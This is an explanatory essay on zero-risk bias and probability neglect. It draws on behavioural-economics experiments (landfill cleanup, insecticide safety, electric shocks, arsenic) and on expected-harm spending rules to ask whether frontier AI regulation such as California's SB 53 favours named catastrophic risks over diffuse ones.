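# Certainty-seeking and probability neglect in the regulation of catastrophic AI risk

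## Two errors about risk and the standard they are measured against

Governments and companies cannot deal with every danger at once, so safety policy largely involves choosing which dangers to address. Psychologists, economists and legal scholars have described two errors people make in these choices. Zero-risk bias is a preference for removing one risk completely when another option would prevent more harm in total. Probability neglect means reacting to how bad an outcome would be with little regard for how likely it is. Much of the research on both concerns pollution, consumer products and terrorism. Critics of AI policy now say that similar errors affect the rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

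Suppose an agency can spend its budget on one of two dangers. Danger A causes 10 expected deaths a year and danger B causes 200. The whole budget would cut A's deaths to 0 or B's to 170, so spending on A would save 10 lives a year and spending on B would save 30. But only spending on A would let the agency announce that it had eliminated a danger, even though 200 people would then be expected to die each year instead of 180.

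### Expected harm and the rule for spending

The expected harm of a danger is the probability of a bad outcome multiplied by its size, summed over outcomes:

expected harm = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + p₃h₃ + …

where each p is a probability and each h the harm that goes with it. A hazard that kills ten people every year without fail has an expected harm of 10 deaths a year. So does a disaster with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 100,000 people, although most generations would never see it happen.

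*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes four meanings of "risk": an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and the product of its probability and consequence. The fourth is the relevant one here. In the paper's example, a language model has a 1% chance of giving a patient incorrect medical advice and the average liability claim costs $500,000, so the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation.

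Expected harm is a simplified version of expected utility, which the economists Zeckhauser and Viscusi (1990) treated as the test of good risk policy in *Risk Within Reason*. To calculate expected utility, an analyst assigns each outcome a value, multiplies that value by the outcome's probability and adds up the results. Expected deaths are calculated the same way, with every death counted equally.

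A spending rule follows. Each next unit of money should go where it removes the most expected harm. The first money spent on a danger usually buys the easy improvements and later money buys less, so an agency that follows the rule will keep switching between dangers until the last unit spent on each removes about the same amount. Economists call the harm removed by that last unit the marginal return. Suppose that the budget in the example comes in five equal parts, with these invented returns:

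| Part of the budget | Deaths averted per year if spent on A | Deaths averted per year if spent on B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 10 |
| Second | 3 | 8 |
| Third | 1 | 6 |
| Fourth | 0.6 | 4 |
| Fifth | 0.4 | 2 |
| All five | 10 | 30 |

The agency should put three parts into B, then one into A (where the first part averts 5 deaths and a fourth part on B would avert only 4), then the last into B. That saves 33 lives a year, against 30 for spending everything on B. A falls to 5 deaths and B to 172. If money could be divided as finely as one liked, the agency would stop at the point where

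−H′(A) = −H′(B)

with H′ standing for the change in a danger's expected harm per extra unit of spending on it. With lumps as large as a fifth of the budget the two sides come out only roughly equal. Nothing in the rule forbids going to zero. If the last part spent on A averted more deaths than the next part spent on B, the agency ought to finish A off. In the table it averts 0.4.

Regulation has often been far from equal returns. Zeckhauser and Viscusi compared American rules by their cost per expected life saved, and found a range from $200,000 for fire protection in aircraft cabins to $132 million for a 1979 rule on diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic hormone, in cattle feed. Agencies caused part of the gap. The Federal Aviation Administration valued a life at lost earnings alone, while regulators set limits on food additives and air pollution without considering cost. But part of the gap came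 from differences in the available opportunities. The equal-returns standard applies to the next unit of money spent, and once every aircraft has fire protection, installing more cannot save another life for $200,000.

### How the two errors differ

Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther (1993), in *Attitudes toward managing hazardous waste*, defined zero-risk bias as a preference for cleaning up one waste site completely even when partial cleanup of two sites with the same resources would save more lives. They put such a choice to legislators, judges, executives and others, and a large minority failed to rank the complete cleanup last when it prevented the fewest cancers. They called this a bias by a consequentialist standard, which judges a decision by whether it brings about the best overall consequences. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), which tests an AI decision model named Jev, uses nearly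 the same definition. The definition requires that another available option would prevent more harm, so it excludes merely wanting a danger gone, or choosing complete removal when the options would save equal numbers of lives.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave probability neglect its name. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) argues that when strong emotions are at work, "people tend to focus on the adverse outcome, not on its likelihood." Sunstein accepted that large differences in probability often change behaviour, but held that they change it much less than they should when people are afraid, as experiments with the threat of electric shocks suggest. Because people tend to sort dangers into those that count and those that do not, they can overreact to a risk or disregard it completely. It may be sensible for one person to treat a 1 in 500,000 risk as zero, but a regulator responsible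 for 200 million people who all face that risk should expect 400 cases.

Either error can occur without the other. An agency that chooses A in the opening example may know every probability exactly and calculate correctly, but value eliminating a risk more than saving twenty extra lives. A frightened public may pay far too much to make a disaster slightly less likely, even with no prospect of eliminating it. Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009) made a similar distinction in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*. They noted that people will pay a special premium to eliminate a risk, but that probability neglect also affects what people will pay merely to reduce one.

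The literature does not always keep to that distinction. In the 2002 essay, Sunstein treated the division of the world into "safe" and "unsafe" as a form of probability neglect and connected it with the certainty effect. This effect is the extra weight people give to a change that makes an outcome certain or impossible, compared with an equal change between intermediate probabilities. For example, people are more enthusiastic about cutting a risk from 0.01 to zero than from 0.04 to 0.03. The certainty effect may well contribute to zero-risk bias, but it differs from neglecting the probability of a frightening event, and a policy can suffer from either alone.

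The two errors can also reinforce each other or conflict. Let A be a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 100,000 people, and let B be 200 unremarkable deaths a year. Fear and zero-risk bias both push the agency towards A. Now suppose the expected deaths stay the same, but A is ten unremarkable deaths a year, which the budget could eliminate, and B is a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills 200,000, which the budget could lower to 0.85 in 1,000. Zero-risk bias still pushes the agency towards A, but fear now pushes it towards B. If the agency acts on fear, it saves more lives in expectation, but for a poor reason. An agency can therefore reach a sensible result through unsound reasoning, and a bad result is not enough to identify which error produced it.

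### Risk aversion, ambiguity aversion and availability

Risk aversion is easy to mistake for either error. A risk-averse person will pay more than the expected loss to avoid a gamble. Sunstein's example is someone who pays $100 to remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $900, when the expected loss is 90 cents. That is extreme caution, but conventional theory allows it. If the same person would also pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of the same loss, where the expected loss is under one cent, they are ignoring the probability. A regulator may likewise decide, on reflection, that one accident with 100,000 dead is worse than 100,000 separate deaths. Under expected utility, such a regulator gives large disasters extra weight but still values halving the chance of a disaster half as much as removing it, whereas a regulator with zero-risk bias values removing it more than twice as much as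 halving it.

Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of unknown probabilities. Many people offered a prize for drawing a red ball prefer an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls to one with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. They care how well they know the probability, so they are not neglecting it. The preference can still lead to more deaths. Zeckhauser and Viscusi compare an option that certainly imposes a risk of 0.002 with one that has a 10% chance of imposing a risk of 0.01 and a 90% chance of imposing none. The uncertain option has an average risk of 0.001, half as large, and they recommend it for a single decision. An unknown probability may be an advantage when people can learn from results. Suppose a standard treatment cures half of all patients, and an experimental one is equally likely to cure everyone or no one. A doctor with two patients should give the first the experimental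 treatment and switch to the standard one for the second if it fails. This yields 1.25 cures on average, compared with 1 if both patients get the standard treatment.

All of this assumes that someone can at least roughly estimate the probabilities. Under Knightian uncertainty, people can name the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. Sunstein conceded in a footnote that people might then do well to follow maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Whether AI catastrophe involves Knightian uncertainty is a separate dispute.

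The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how frequent something is by how easily examples come to mind. People on flood plains buy much less insurance when there has been no recent flood, and the share of people with earthquake insurance rises sharply after an earthquake, then declines as memories fade. Availability distorts people's estimate of a probability, whereas people who neglect probability fail to use the estimate even when it is accurate. Zeckhauser and Sunstein list misperceiving a risk and neglecting its probability as separate causes of overreaction. In principle, one can tell the two apart by giving people the correct figure, since those misled by availability should then change course and those who neglect probability will change very little. Availability can also lead to inaction, because people easily overlook a danger with no memorable example.

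### Named and diffuse risks from AI

In AI policy, the nearest thing to danger A is what may be called a named risk, which a rule identifies by a specific event or pathway. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, includes a clear example in its definition of "catastrophic risk". According to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly, the term covers a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident involving certain listed conduct. *California SB 53 September 2025* (Emerging Technology Observatory, 2025) gives the text of the list, which begins with expert-level assistance in creating or releasing weapons such as chemical ones.

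A diffuse risk is harm spread over many people, causes or years, with no single event to point to. Kasirzadeh's examples include AI systems that generate and amplify false content at scale and so undermine public trust. No single false article measurably damages public trust in institutions, and no official could ever declare the problem over on a given day. SB 53's definition excludes such harm because it requires a single incident. Under that definition, 50,000 deaths in 50,000 separate incidents would not meet the threshold, although one attack with 51 deaths can.

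That does not make the definition a case of zero-risk bias. Legislators have reason to name events and set thresholds, because companies and courts must be able to tell what the law covers. A named risk also need not be the smaller one, as A was in the example, since a biological weapon could kill a great many people. But diffuse risks can be large too. Kasirzadeh argues that lesser disruptions from AI could accumulate, weakening institutions and markets until a modest shock caused an irreversible collapse.

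The question is whether AI rules and public demands follow the size of risks or the appeal of removing some of them. *Nirvana AI Governance* (2025) charges that some researchers and policymakers drift towards zero-risk approaches because they compare a world with AI to an ideal world with no risk. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) accuses large AI companies of flooding public debate with potential future risks. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) takes the opposite side, likening warnings about AI to engineers' warnings to NASA before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. It argues that a large enough possible disaster deserves attention even at a low probability, and adds that the probabilities claimed for AI disaster are very far from tiny.

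Deciding between these accusations requires at least a rough estimate of the harm on each side and of how much of it additional money or effort would remove. Showing that a law singles out frightening events is not enough. The decision also requires a view on whether expected harm is the right measure, which many people deny. Zeckhauser and Viscusi called society's management of risk "deeply flawed". Linnerooth-Bayer (1993) questioned that verdict in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?* and raised the issue of risk equity, or how fairly danger is distributed among people. Sunstein also allowed that ordinary people sometimes rationally care about values that experts disregard. A rule that saves fewer lives than it could may be serving one of those values, and anyone who calls it biased has to rule that out first.

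## Why people pay more to remove a risk than to reduce it

Someone who prefers to eliminate a small danger may value something that a count of lives doesn't capture, or may overrate the final reduction to zero. Psychologists have mostly pursued the second explanation, beginning with the certainty effect. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described it in 1979 as part of prospect theory, their account of how people actually choose between gambles.

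Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, offered people either a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45. The gamble is worth $36 on average, yet 78% took the sure $30. Ordinary risk aversion could explain that result, but not its combination with a second one. Another group chose between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45, and 58% chose the $45. Under expected utility, dividing both probabilities by four doesn't change which option a person prefers, so anyone who prefers the sure $30 in the first choice must also prefer the 25% chance of $30 in the second. Instead, the share choosing the $30 fell from 78% to 42% when it was no longer certain.

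### From probabilities to decision weights

In prospect theory, an outcome counts in proportion to a decision weight, which depends on its probability but usually differs from it. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated the weight with this function:

w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

If g is 1, the weight equals the probability. The values they estimated were below 1, which gives small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. At 0.69, the median value for losses, the weight of a 1% risk is 0.01^0.69 / (0.01^0.69 + 0.99^0.69)^(1/0.69) = 0.0397. This is about four times the probability, and eliminating the risk reduces the weight to zero.

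Each change below lowers the probability of a loss by one percentage point, so a calculation of expected harm would treat them all as equal:

| Change in probability | Decision weight removed |
|---|---|
| 51% to 50% | 0.0063 |
| 5% to 4% | 0.0145 |
| 2% to 1% | 0.0227 |
| 1% to 0 | 0.0397 |

Cutting a risk from 1% to 0% removes 2.7 times as much weight as cutting it from 5% to 4%. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to diminishing sensitivity, meaning that a change in probability makes less of an impression the further it is from the boundaries of impossibility and certainty.

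For a very small risk with probability p, the weight is close to p raised to the power 0.69. Halving such a risk removes only 38% of its weight, so people who weighed risks this way would value removing it about 2.6 times as much as halving it, compared with twice as much under expected utility.

The estimates come from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who chose between sums of money and received a flat fee whatever they chose. The function fits well between 5% and 95%, but the last two rows of the table fall outside that range. The students' answers at 1% were uneven. The median student treated a 1% chance of losing $200 as equal to a sure loss of $3, and a 1% chance of losing $400 as equal to a sure loss of $14, when the expected losses were $2 and $4. Tversky and Kahneman warned that people may greatly overweight very small probabilities or neglect them altogether. Many of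 the risks regulators deal with are far below 1%, where the function can't be used to predict whether people will overweight a risk or neglect it.

### When a risk only looks removed

The 1981 experiments also included a two-stage version of the gamble. In the first stage, a player has a 75% chance of leaving with nothing and a 25% chance of going on to the second. Players who go on get either a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45, but they must choose between these before the game begins. Over the whole game, the options are a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45, the same choice in which most people preferred the $45. In the two-stage version, 74% preferred the $30. They apparently ignored the first stage and treated the $30 as certain, although they had only a 25% chance of getting it.

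Tversky and Kahneman named this the pseudocertainty effect, and it is harder to defend than the certainty effect. A person may have some reason to value certainty for its own sake, but here nothing is certain, and the money and the odds are the same under both descriptions.

There are many chances to make the same mistake in safety policy, because whether a policy seems to eliminate a risk depends partly on how narrowly officials define that risk. Suppose that two chemicals in a town's water each cause five cancers a year. A charcoal filter would remove all of one chemical and none of the other, while a membrane filter would remove half of each. Either filter would prevent five cancers a year and leave five. But if the town buys the charcoal filter, it can truthfully announce that it has eliminated a carcinogen. Residents who think only about that chemical will see the risk as gone, though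 the combined risk from the two chemicals has only fallen by half.

### What shoppers would pay for a safe product

Gambling for money is some way from buying safety. Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1987), in *An Investigation of the Rationality of Consumer Valuations of Multiple Health Risks*, came closer by surveying more than 1,500 consumers in Greensboro, North Carolina. Interviewers showed each person a fictitious but professionally labelled insecticide, priced at $10, or toilet bowl cleaner, priced at $2. They explained that the product caused two kinds of injury, such as skin poisoning and inhalation poisoning, and that each kind occurred 15 times per 10,000 bottles. Then they asked how much more the person would pay for safer versions. The answers imply these average values for each further cut of five injuries of both kinds:

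| Injuries of each kind per 10,000 bottles | Insecticide, no young children at home | Insecticide, young children at home | Cleaner, no young children at home | Cleaner, young children at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 10 | $1.04 | $1.84 | $0.65 | $0.99 |
| 10 to 5 | $0.34 | $0.54 | $0.19 | $0.24 |
| 5 to 0 | $2.41 | $5.71 | $0.83 | $0.99 |

People valued the cut from 5 to 0 between four and eleven times as much as the cut from 10 to 5. In three of the four groups they also valued it more than the cut from 15 to 10, and in the fourth they valued the two equally. In every group, at least 59% of people valued the cut from 5 to 0 above the cut from 10 to 5, and no more than 11% did the reverse, so the result was not produced by a few big spenders.

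Conventional theory implies that each further cut in risk should be worth a little less, because a person who has already bought some safety has less money left and is less likely to be hurt. Viscusi and colleagues therefore took the fall between the first two rows as support for the theory. But spending a dollar or two hardly makes a household poorer, and the chance of injury was tiny to begin with, so neither reason can explain a fall of two-thirds or more. Perhaps many shoppers would pay about the same for any reduction in risk and much more to eliminate it, which would fit the division Sunstein described.

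The survey also found strong resistance to any increase in risk. When interviewers described a product with 16 injuries of each kind instead of 15, between 62% and 77% of people, depending on the group, said it would be too risky to buy at any discount. Neither product was risk-free, so a preference for zero risk cannot explain this reaction. A new hazard can provoke both reactions, since it increases risk and ends a state of zero risk.

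Nobody in the study bought anything. Viscusi and colleagues said they had designed it to test hypotheses about behaviour, and that it could not show how much the general public would pay.

### The two-city landfill problem

Baron and colleagues asked respondents to choose between groups of strangers, as a regulator does, rather than buy safety for one household, as a shopper does. In the scenario, landfills were leaking into the groundwater of two cities. The leaks would cause 8 cancers a year in a city of 2,000,000 people and 4 in a city of 1,000,000. Funds were limited, and respondents had to rank three plans. For half of them, all the plans prevented the same number of cancers. For the other half, complete cleanup prevented one fewer.

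| Plan | Cancers left in the larger city | Cancers left in the smaller city | Cancers prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the harm in both cities | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Concentrate on the larger city | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Clean up the smaller city's landfill completely (equal version) | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Clean up the smaller city's landfill completely (worse version) | 7 | 0 | 5 |

In the version where complete cleanup saved as many lives as the other options, 18% of respondents ranked it best. In the version where it saved fewer, 42% did not rank it last.

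Only 11% ranked complete cleanup best, so only they would have chosen it and accepted an extra cancer each year. This is a better measure of the bias than the 42% that people often quote, which also includes everyone who ranked complete cleanup in the middle, below at least one plan that prevented more cancers.

If respondents had ranked the plans at random, 33% would have put complete cleanup first and 67% would not have put it last. The actual figures were 11% and 42%, so on balance respondents leaned against complete cleanup. But careless answers cannot explain all of the 42%, because random rankings would put complete cleanup in the middle only as often as first, and about 31% of respondents put it in the middle. Some may have liked halving the harm in both cities best, but preferred cleaning up one site completely to leaving three cancers in each city. That would be a preference for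 eliminating a risk, though one too weak to decide which plan they would adopt.

The decision weights from the gambling experiment imply a stronger preference for complete cleanup than people showed. Every resident of either city starts with the same yearly cancer risk, 4 in a million. If we convert each person's risk into a decision weight and add up the weight that each plan removes, complete cleanup beats the next best plan by 17% in the equal version and by 1% in the worse one. Yet few people ranked it first in either version. The comparison is rough, because it applies the function far outside the range where it fits, but it suggests that people do not treat other people's cancer risks the way the students treated their own money.

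Legislators, judges and environmentalists showed the bias most often, while economists and experts on hazardous waste policy showed it least. Baron and colleagues noted that many of the experts had economic or statistical training. These group differences may be unreliable because most people in every group did not reply. The judges, who were retired or semi-retired and worked as arbitrators, returned 89 of 200 questionnaires (44.5%). Return rates were between 28% and 35% for environmentalists, experts and economists, and 14.4% for chief executives of oil and chemical companies. Legislators returned only 104 of 1,170 (8.9%), and their staff were allowed to answer for them. The researchers did not regard the samples as representative, and they called their conclusions about bias tentative because they could not tell from a mailed questionnaire why people answered as they did.

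More people in the survey wanted a company to clean up its own waste, even when that waste was harmless, than showed any preference for reducing a risk to zero. In one question, a company had broken government standards and left waste at a remote site, where it was harmless to people. A second company, now out of business, had left identical waste on the edge of a fast-growing town, where it was dangerous. Both sites would cost the same to clean up. Asked what the surviving company should have to do, 51% ranked cleaning up its own harmless waste above cleaning up the dangerous waste.

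Deterrence seems to have mattered little to these respondents, though it could justify their answer. In a separate pair of cases, the researchers said that higher charges would lead companies to adopt cleaner technology in one case and to stop making a highly beneficial product in the other. About three-quarters of respondents (317 of 410) assigned the company the same share of the cost in both. Most of those who wanted polluters to deal with their own waste were probably thinking about responsibility for past conduct. Baron and colleagues noted that law and custom contain the same idea, possibly for good reason.

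When asked about harmless waste alone, a smaller group (17%) said that the company should clean it up regardless of the expense. This group included 40% of environmentalists but only 3% of experts. The question described the waste as harmless to people, so some of the group may have been thinking of harm to animals.

These answers make it harder to infer zero-risk bias from policy alone. Baron and colleagues suggested that the bias might help explain why Superfund, the American law on hazardous waste sites, aims at complete cleanups. But a public that wants to hold polluters responsible could produce much the same law without caring whether the risk is eliminated.

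### Fairness, context and larger risks

Elisabeth Schneider and colleagues ran four studies to find out how far zero-risk bias depends on the way researchers measure it (*Zeitschrift für Psychologie*, special issue *Applied Psychological Measurement*, 2017). They compared questionnaires with behavioural tasks, and forced choices with tasks in which people could divide resources freely. The bias appeared with each method, but more often in abstract tasks than in concrete ones. People's choices did not correlate between tasks, so a zero-risk choice in one task did not help to predict what the same person would do in another. The journal's editors concluded that the bias is replicable, but that as a measure of differences between people it is "labile and highly context sensitive".

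The landfill result therefore doesn't show that 42% of people, or even 11%, have a lasting preference for zero risk. The same people might answer differently if asked about a real landfill near a real town.

Schneider and colleagues also found that choices depended on who or what bore the risk. People thought it appropriate to remove all the risk from one lottery urn and leave it in another, but they were less willing to do this with persons in a health scenario, where fairness influenced their choices. Fairness may also have reduced support for complete cleanup in the landfill problem. Halving the harm in both cities leaves every resident with a risk of 2 in a million. Complete cleanup leaves one city with no risk from its landfill and the other with 3 or 3.5 in a million, depending on the version. A person can reject that outcome as unfair regardless of the total number of cancers.

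There is also evidence that people prefer to tackle big risks. Horowitz and Carson (1993), in *Baseline Risk and Preference for Reductions in Risk-to-Life*, surveyed members of two parent-teacher associations. Respondents ranked eight hazards, such as radon, car exhaust and pesticide residues on food, by where they would want the government to spend $50 million a year. They also ranked them by how many deaths each was causing, how many it would cause in 20 years and how likely it was to harm them personally. In both surveys (68 and 104 complete responses), people tended to prioritize the hazards they believed to be largest.

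Horowitz and Carson tested whether people prefer to reduce larger hazards because they expect the same money to save more lives there. They had respondents rank the hazards by how many deaths the government could prevent with equal spending. Respondents favoured hazards on which they thought the government would be effective, and hazards that seriously damaged plants and wildlife, but they still preferred larger hazards after the researchers allowed for both. Horowitz and Carson inferred that people value a life saved from a large risk more than one saved from a small risk.

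If that is right, people depart from the rule of equal returns in opposite directions. Zero-risk bias favours spending on small dangers that an agency can eliminate, while the preference Horowitz and Carson found favours spending on large ones. The two can coexist because none of the choices in the parent-teacher surveys offered to eliminate a risk. People may care most about the largest hazard until someone offers to remove a smaller one completely. The surveys also measured risks as respondents saw them, so a parent who overestimates deaths from pesticide residues will count a small hazard as a large one.

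### Whether peace of mind justifies the premium

A strong preference for removing a risk is not necessarily mistaken, because removing a risk may bring benefits that reducing it does not. A parent who buys a cleaner that cannot poison a child no longer has to worry about poisoning or keep the bottle on a high shelf. Viscusi and colleagues accepted that paying to avoid anxiety can be rational. They also listed two explanations for the premium that reflect less well on people's judgement. People may overweight small probabilities, as prospect theory describes, or they may overestimate a small risk. Someone who believes that a 1 in 1,000 risk is 1 in 100, but correctly sees zero risk as zero, will think that eliminating the risk removes ten times as much risk as it does.

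The survey partly tested whether people pay extra because any remaining danger keeps them worried. If so, they should pay more to eliminate both kinds of injury together than the sum of what they would pay to eliminate each alone, because only eliminating both leaves no danger to worry about. But people without young children would pay $2.05 to eliminate inhalation poisoning from the insecticide and $1.85 to eliminate skin poisoning, a total of $3.90, and only $3.78 to eliminate both. The difference was not statistically significant in any of the four groups. Viscusi and colleagues concluded that anxiety and the effort of thinking about risk did not explain the premium, and that overestimating small probabilities was a more likely cause.

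The test has two weaknesses. People may worry about each kind of injury separately, so a parent may feel relief when child poisoning is no longer possible, even if the spray can still irritate adult lungs. The estimate was also imprecise for the insecticide in homes with young children, where worry was probably greatest. Those parents would pay $1.11 more for removing both risks than for removing each separately, but the standard error was $1.27, so the true difference could be zero or three dollars.

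Peace of mind may still count for something in public decisions. In the worse version of the landfill problem, complete cleanup frees a million people from a risk but results in one extra cancer a year. If society would spend $5 million to prevent one cancer, complete cleanup would be justified only if relief from worry were worth an average of at least $5 a year to each of those million people, beyond the benefit of the lower risk itself. That is a modest sum, but residents who have never thought about a risk of 4 in a million gain no relief when it disappears, and the two million people in the other city may worry more when they learn that their own landfill is still leaking. If the worry comes from overestimating the danger, accurate information might also relieve it at a lower cost than complete cleanup.

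Savings on monitoring are easier to count. A partly cleaned landfill needs regular well tests, perhaps for decades, while a completely clean one may not need them. An agency should subtract the cost of those tests from the cost of complete cleanup, and may then find that complete cleanup prevents more harm for the money. But officials can skip the tests only if they are confident that no waste remains.

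## When the size of a disaster crowds out its probability

The amount people pay for safety can be out of proportion to the size of a risk when they pay extra to reduce it to zero, and perhaps also when they are afraid. In his 2002 essay on probability neglect, Sunstein argued that strong emotion makes people neglect probability, and that even calm people barely distinguish one small probability from another. The evidence for one of these claims is much better than for the other.

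The second claim makes the first harder to test. A frightened person who treats 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million alike might do the same when calm. An experiment supports the first claim only if it shows that fear makes people less sensitive to probability than they already were.

### Small probabilities without fear

In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) studied how people judge the likelihood of rare accidents, such as one at a chemical plant. In a comparison that Sunstein found especially striking, people offered the same average insurance premium whether the risk was 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. Under conventional theory, payments for small reductions in risk should be nearly proportional to the reduction, so the first group should have offered about 100 times as much as the third. Premiums were also about the same for risks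 of 1 in 650, 1 in 6,300 and 1 in 68,000.

Each person in these comparisons saw only one probability. Someone who hears "1 in a million" knows the risk is small but may have no idea whether it justifies paying one dollar or fifty. Kunreuther and colleagues concluded that people can judge differences between low probabilities only when they have fairly rich information to compare them with. If so, people may care about probability but be unable to use one given on its own.

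But people who see both figures also respond too little to the difference between them. Sunstein cites two surveys by Michael Jones-Lee and colleagues. In the first, from 1985, more than 40% of respondents would pay the same amount to reduce their chance of death even after that chance changed greatly. In the second, from 1995, people would pay only 20% more to cut the risk of a serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000, although theory implies they should pay three times as much. Other researchers found that people making hypothetical management decisions rarely asked for probabilities.

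Most of these respondents had nothing at stake in their answers, and people seem to take more account of probability in actual markets. Sunstein noted that risky jobs pay higher wages and that car prices reflect differences in the chance of serious injury. A minority of buyers who pay attention to the odds may be enough to move a price, even if most buyers neglect them. A similar minority of voters has less power over a law, so probability neglect could do more damage in politics than in markets.

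### Zero or far too much

In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) had participants bid real money for insurance against a $4 loss, with probabilities from 1% to 90%. Average bids were close to the expected loss except at 1%, where the expected loss was 4 cents. There the bids split into two clusters, with some people bidding nothing and others bidding much more than the insurance was worth. The split appeared again when the researchers raised the loss to $40, and it lasted through 50 rounds. Participants may have learned little from experience, because a loss with a 1% chance per round has about a 60% chance of never occurring in 50 rounds.

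*Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (2012) reports a similar split over insurance against large but very unlikely losses. Many people would pay nothing, and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the researchers left the probability vague, fewer people refused to pay and the rest paid more. Multiplying a vague probability by 1,000 had almost no effect on payments, which depended much more on how worried people were than on how likely they thought the loss was.

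This pattern predicts neglect as well as panic, so demand for protection can change abruptly while the danger stays the same. Suppose that 100 households each face a 1% chance of losing $40, for a combined expected loss of $40. Ninety households dismiss the risk, and the other ten would pay $2 each for full protection, a total of $20, or half of what the protection is worth. Then an accident in another town leads 80 more households to take the danger seriously, though everyone knows that the chance is still 1%. Now 90 households would pay $2 each, a total of $180, or four and a half times what the protection is worth.

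An average can hide both mistakes. If half the households would pay nothing and half would pay 80 cents, the average equals the expected loss of 40 cents, although no household has valued the protection correctly.

Dismissing a risk can do as much harm as overreacting to it. Sunstein mentions a study in which people learned that their chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 (1 in 4 million) per car trip, and 90% said they would not wear a seat belt. Over 40,000 trips, the risk adds up to about 1%. In *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020) note that people tend to prepare too little for rare catastrophes, and examine whether stating the risk over a longer period helps.

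People can react this way without dread. Participants in the McClelland experiments stood to lose $4 or $40, and they still split between ignoring the risk and overpaying.

### Electric shocks

The best-known evidence about emotion comes from Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. They asked people to imagine an experiment with some chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and to say how much they would pay to avoid taking part. Other people answered the same question about a possible $20 penalty. Each person considered only one probability. The median payments were:

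| Outcome to avoid | 1% chance | 99% chance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 | 18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 | 1.4 |

If people paid in proportion to the risk, they would pay 99 times as much in the second column as in the first. Even the people facing a penalty fell well short of that ratio, mainly because they would pay $1 to avoid an expected loss of 20 cents. But the people facing a shock hardly distinguished an unlikely shock from an almost certain one.

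Zeckhauser and Sunstein also report that the median payment to avoid a certain shock was $19.86, which complicates the result. If that is the full value of avoiding a shock, people assigned 35% of it to the first percentage point of risk, 15% to the next 98 points and 50% to the last one. People who ignored probability altogether would have paid as much to avoid a 99% chance of a shock as to avoid a certain one. These people paid half as much to avoid the 99% chance, so they cared a great deal about the difference between certain and nearly certain.

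Rottenstreich and Hsee proposed that emotional outcomes make prospect theory's weighting function more curved, so that people become more sensitive to departures from impossibility and certainty and less sensitive to changes in between. They did not claim that people ignored the odds, so Sunstein went further than they did when he used their experiment as the clearest demonstration of probability neglect.

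### Arsenic in drinking water

Sunstein also ran an experiment, with 83 law students at the University of Chicago. They stated the most they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water, choosing from seven amounts between $0 and "$800 or more". The risk was 1 in a million for some students and 1 in 100,000 for others. Half the students read a plain description, while the rest read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful" and ate away at the internal organs. Zeckhauser and Sunstein later repeated the experiment with 67 students at Harvard. The mean payments were:

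| Group | Risk of 1 in 1,000,000 | Risk of 1 in 100,000 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, plain description | $71.25 | $194.44 | 173% |
| Chicago, gruesome description | $132.95 | $241.30 | 81% |
| Harvard, plain description | $59.21 | $241.25 | 307% |
| Harvard, gruesome description | $211.67 | $250.00 | 18% |

At Chicago, the tenfold rise in risk increased payments by a smaller percentage when the description was gruesome, as Sunstein had predicted. But the difference was not statistically significant, and with about 20 students in each group, chance could easily have produced it. The difference also almost disappears in dollars. The higher risk added $123 to the average payment after the plain description and $108 after the gruesome one. Percentages are the fairer comparison, because a worse death should raise payments by the same proportion at both levels of risk.

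The Chicago data support Sunstein's second claim better. With the two descriptions combined, the tenfold rise in risk increased the average payment by only 113%, from $103.57 to $220.73, a statistically significant difference. Those sums imply that preventing one cancer is worth $104 million when the risk is 1 in a million and $22 million when it is 1 in 100,000. An agency that took the answers literally would spend almost five times as much to prevent each cancer at the smaller risk.

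Even in this result, the certainty effect may account for part of the students' apparent probability neglect. Sunstein acknowledged that they were all paying to eliminate a risk. Some may have offered a fixed sum for reaching zero, whatever the starting probability.

The Harvard results fit the first claim much better, and Zeckhauser and Sunstein report that the difference between the two descriptions was highly significant. But each group had only 13 to 20 students. Among those who read the gruesome description, the median payment fell from $200 to $100 when the risk rose tenfold. Probability neglect predicts that payments will stay level, so the fall suggests that the answers were noisy.

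In a later class, Zeckhauser and Sunstein asked the same Harvard students what they would have to be paid to accept a shock. The students had a reason to answer honestly, because anyone who named a price below the experimenters' price would be paid the experimenters' price and face the shock. For a shock right after class, the median price was $50 both when the shock was certain and when its chance was only 1%. The experiment included no comparison with a loss of money, so the result cannot show that emotion was responsible. Some students may just have been setting a price for agreeing to take part.

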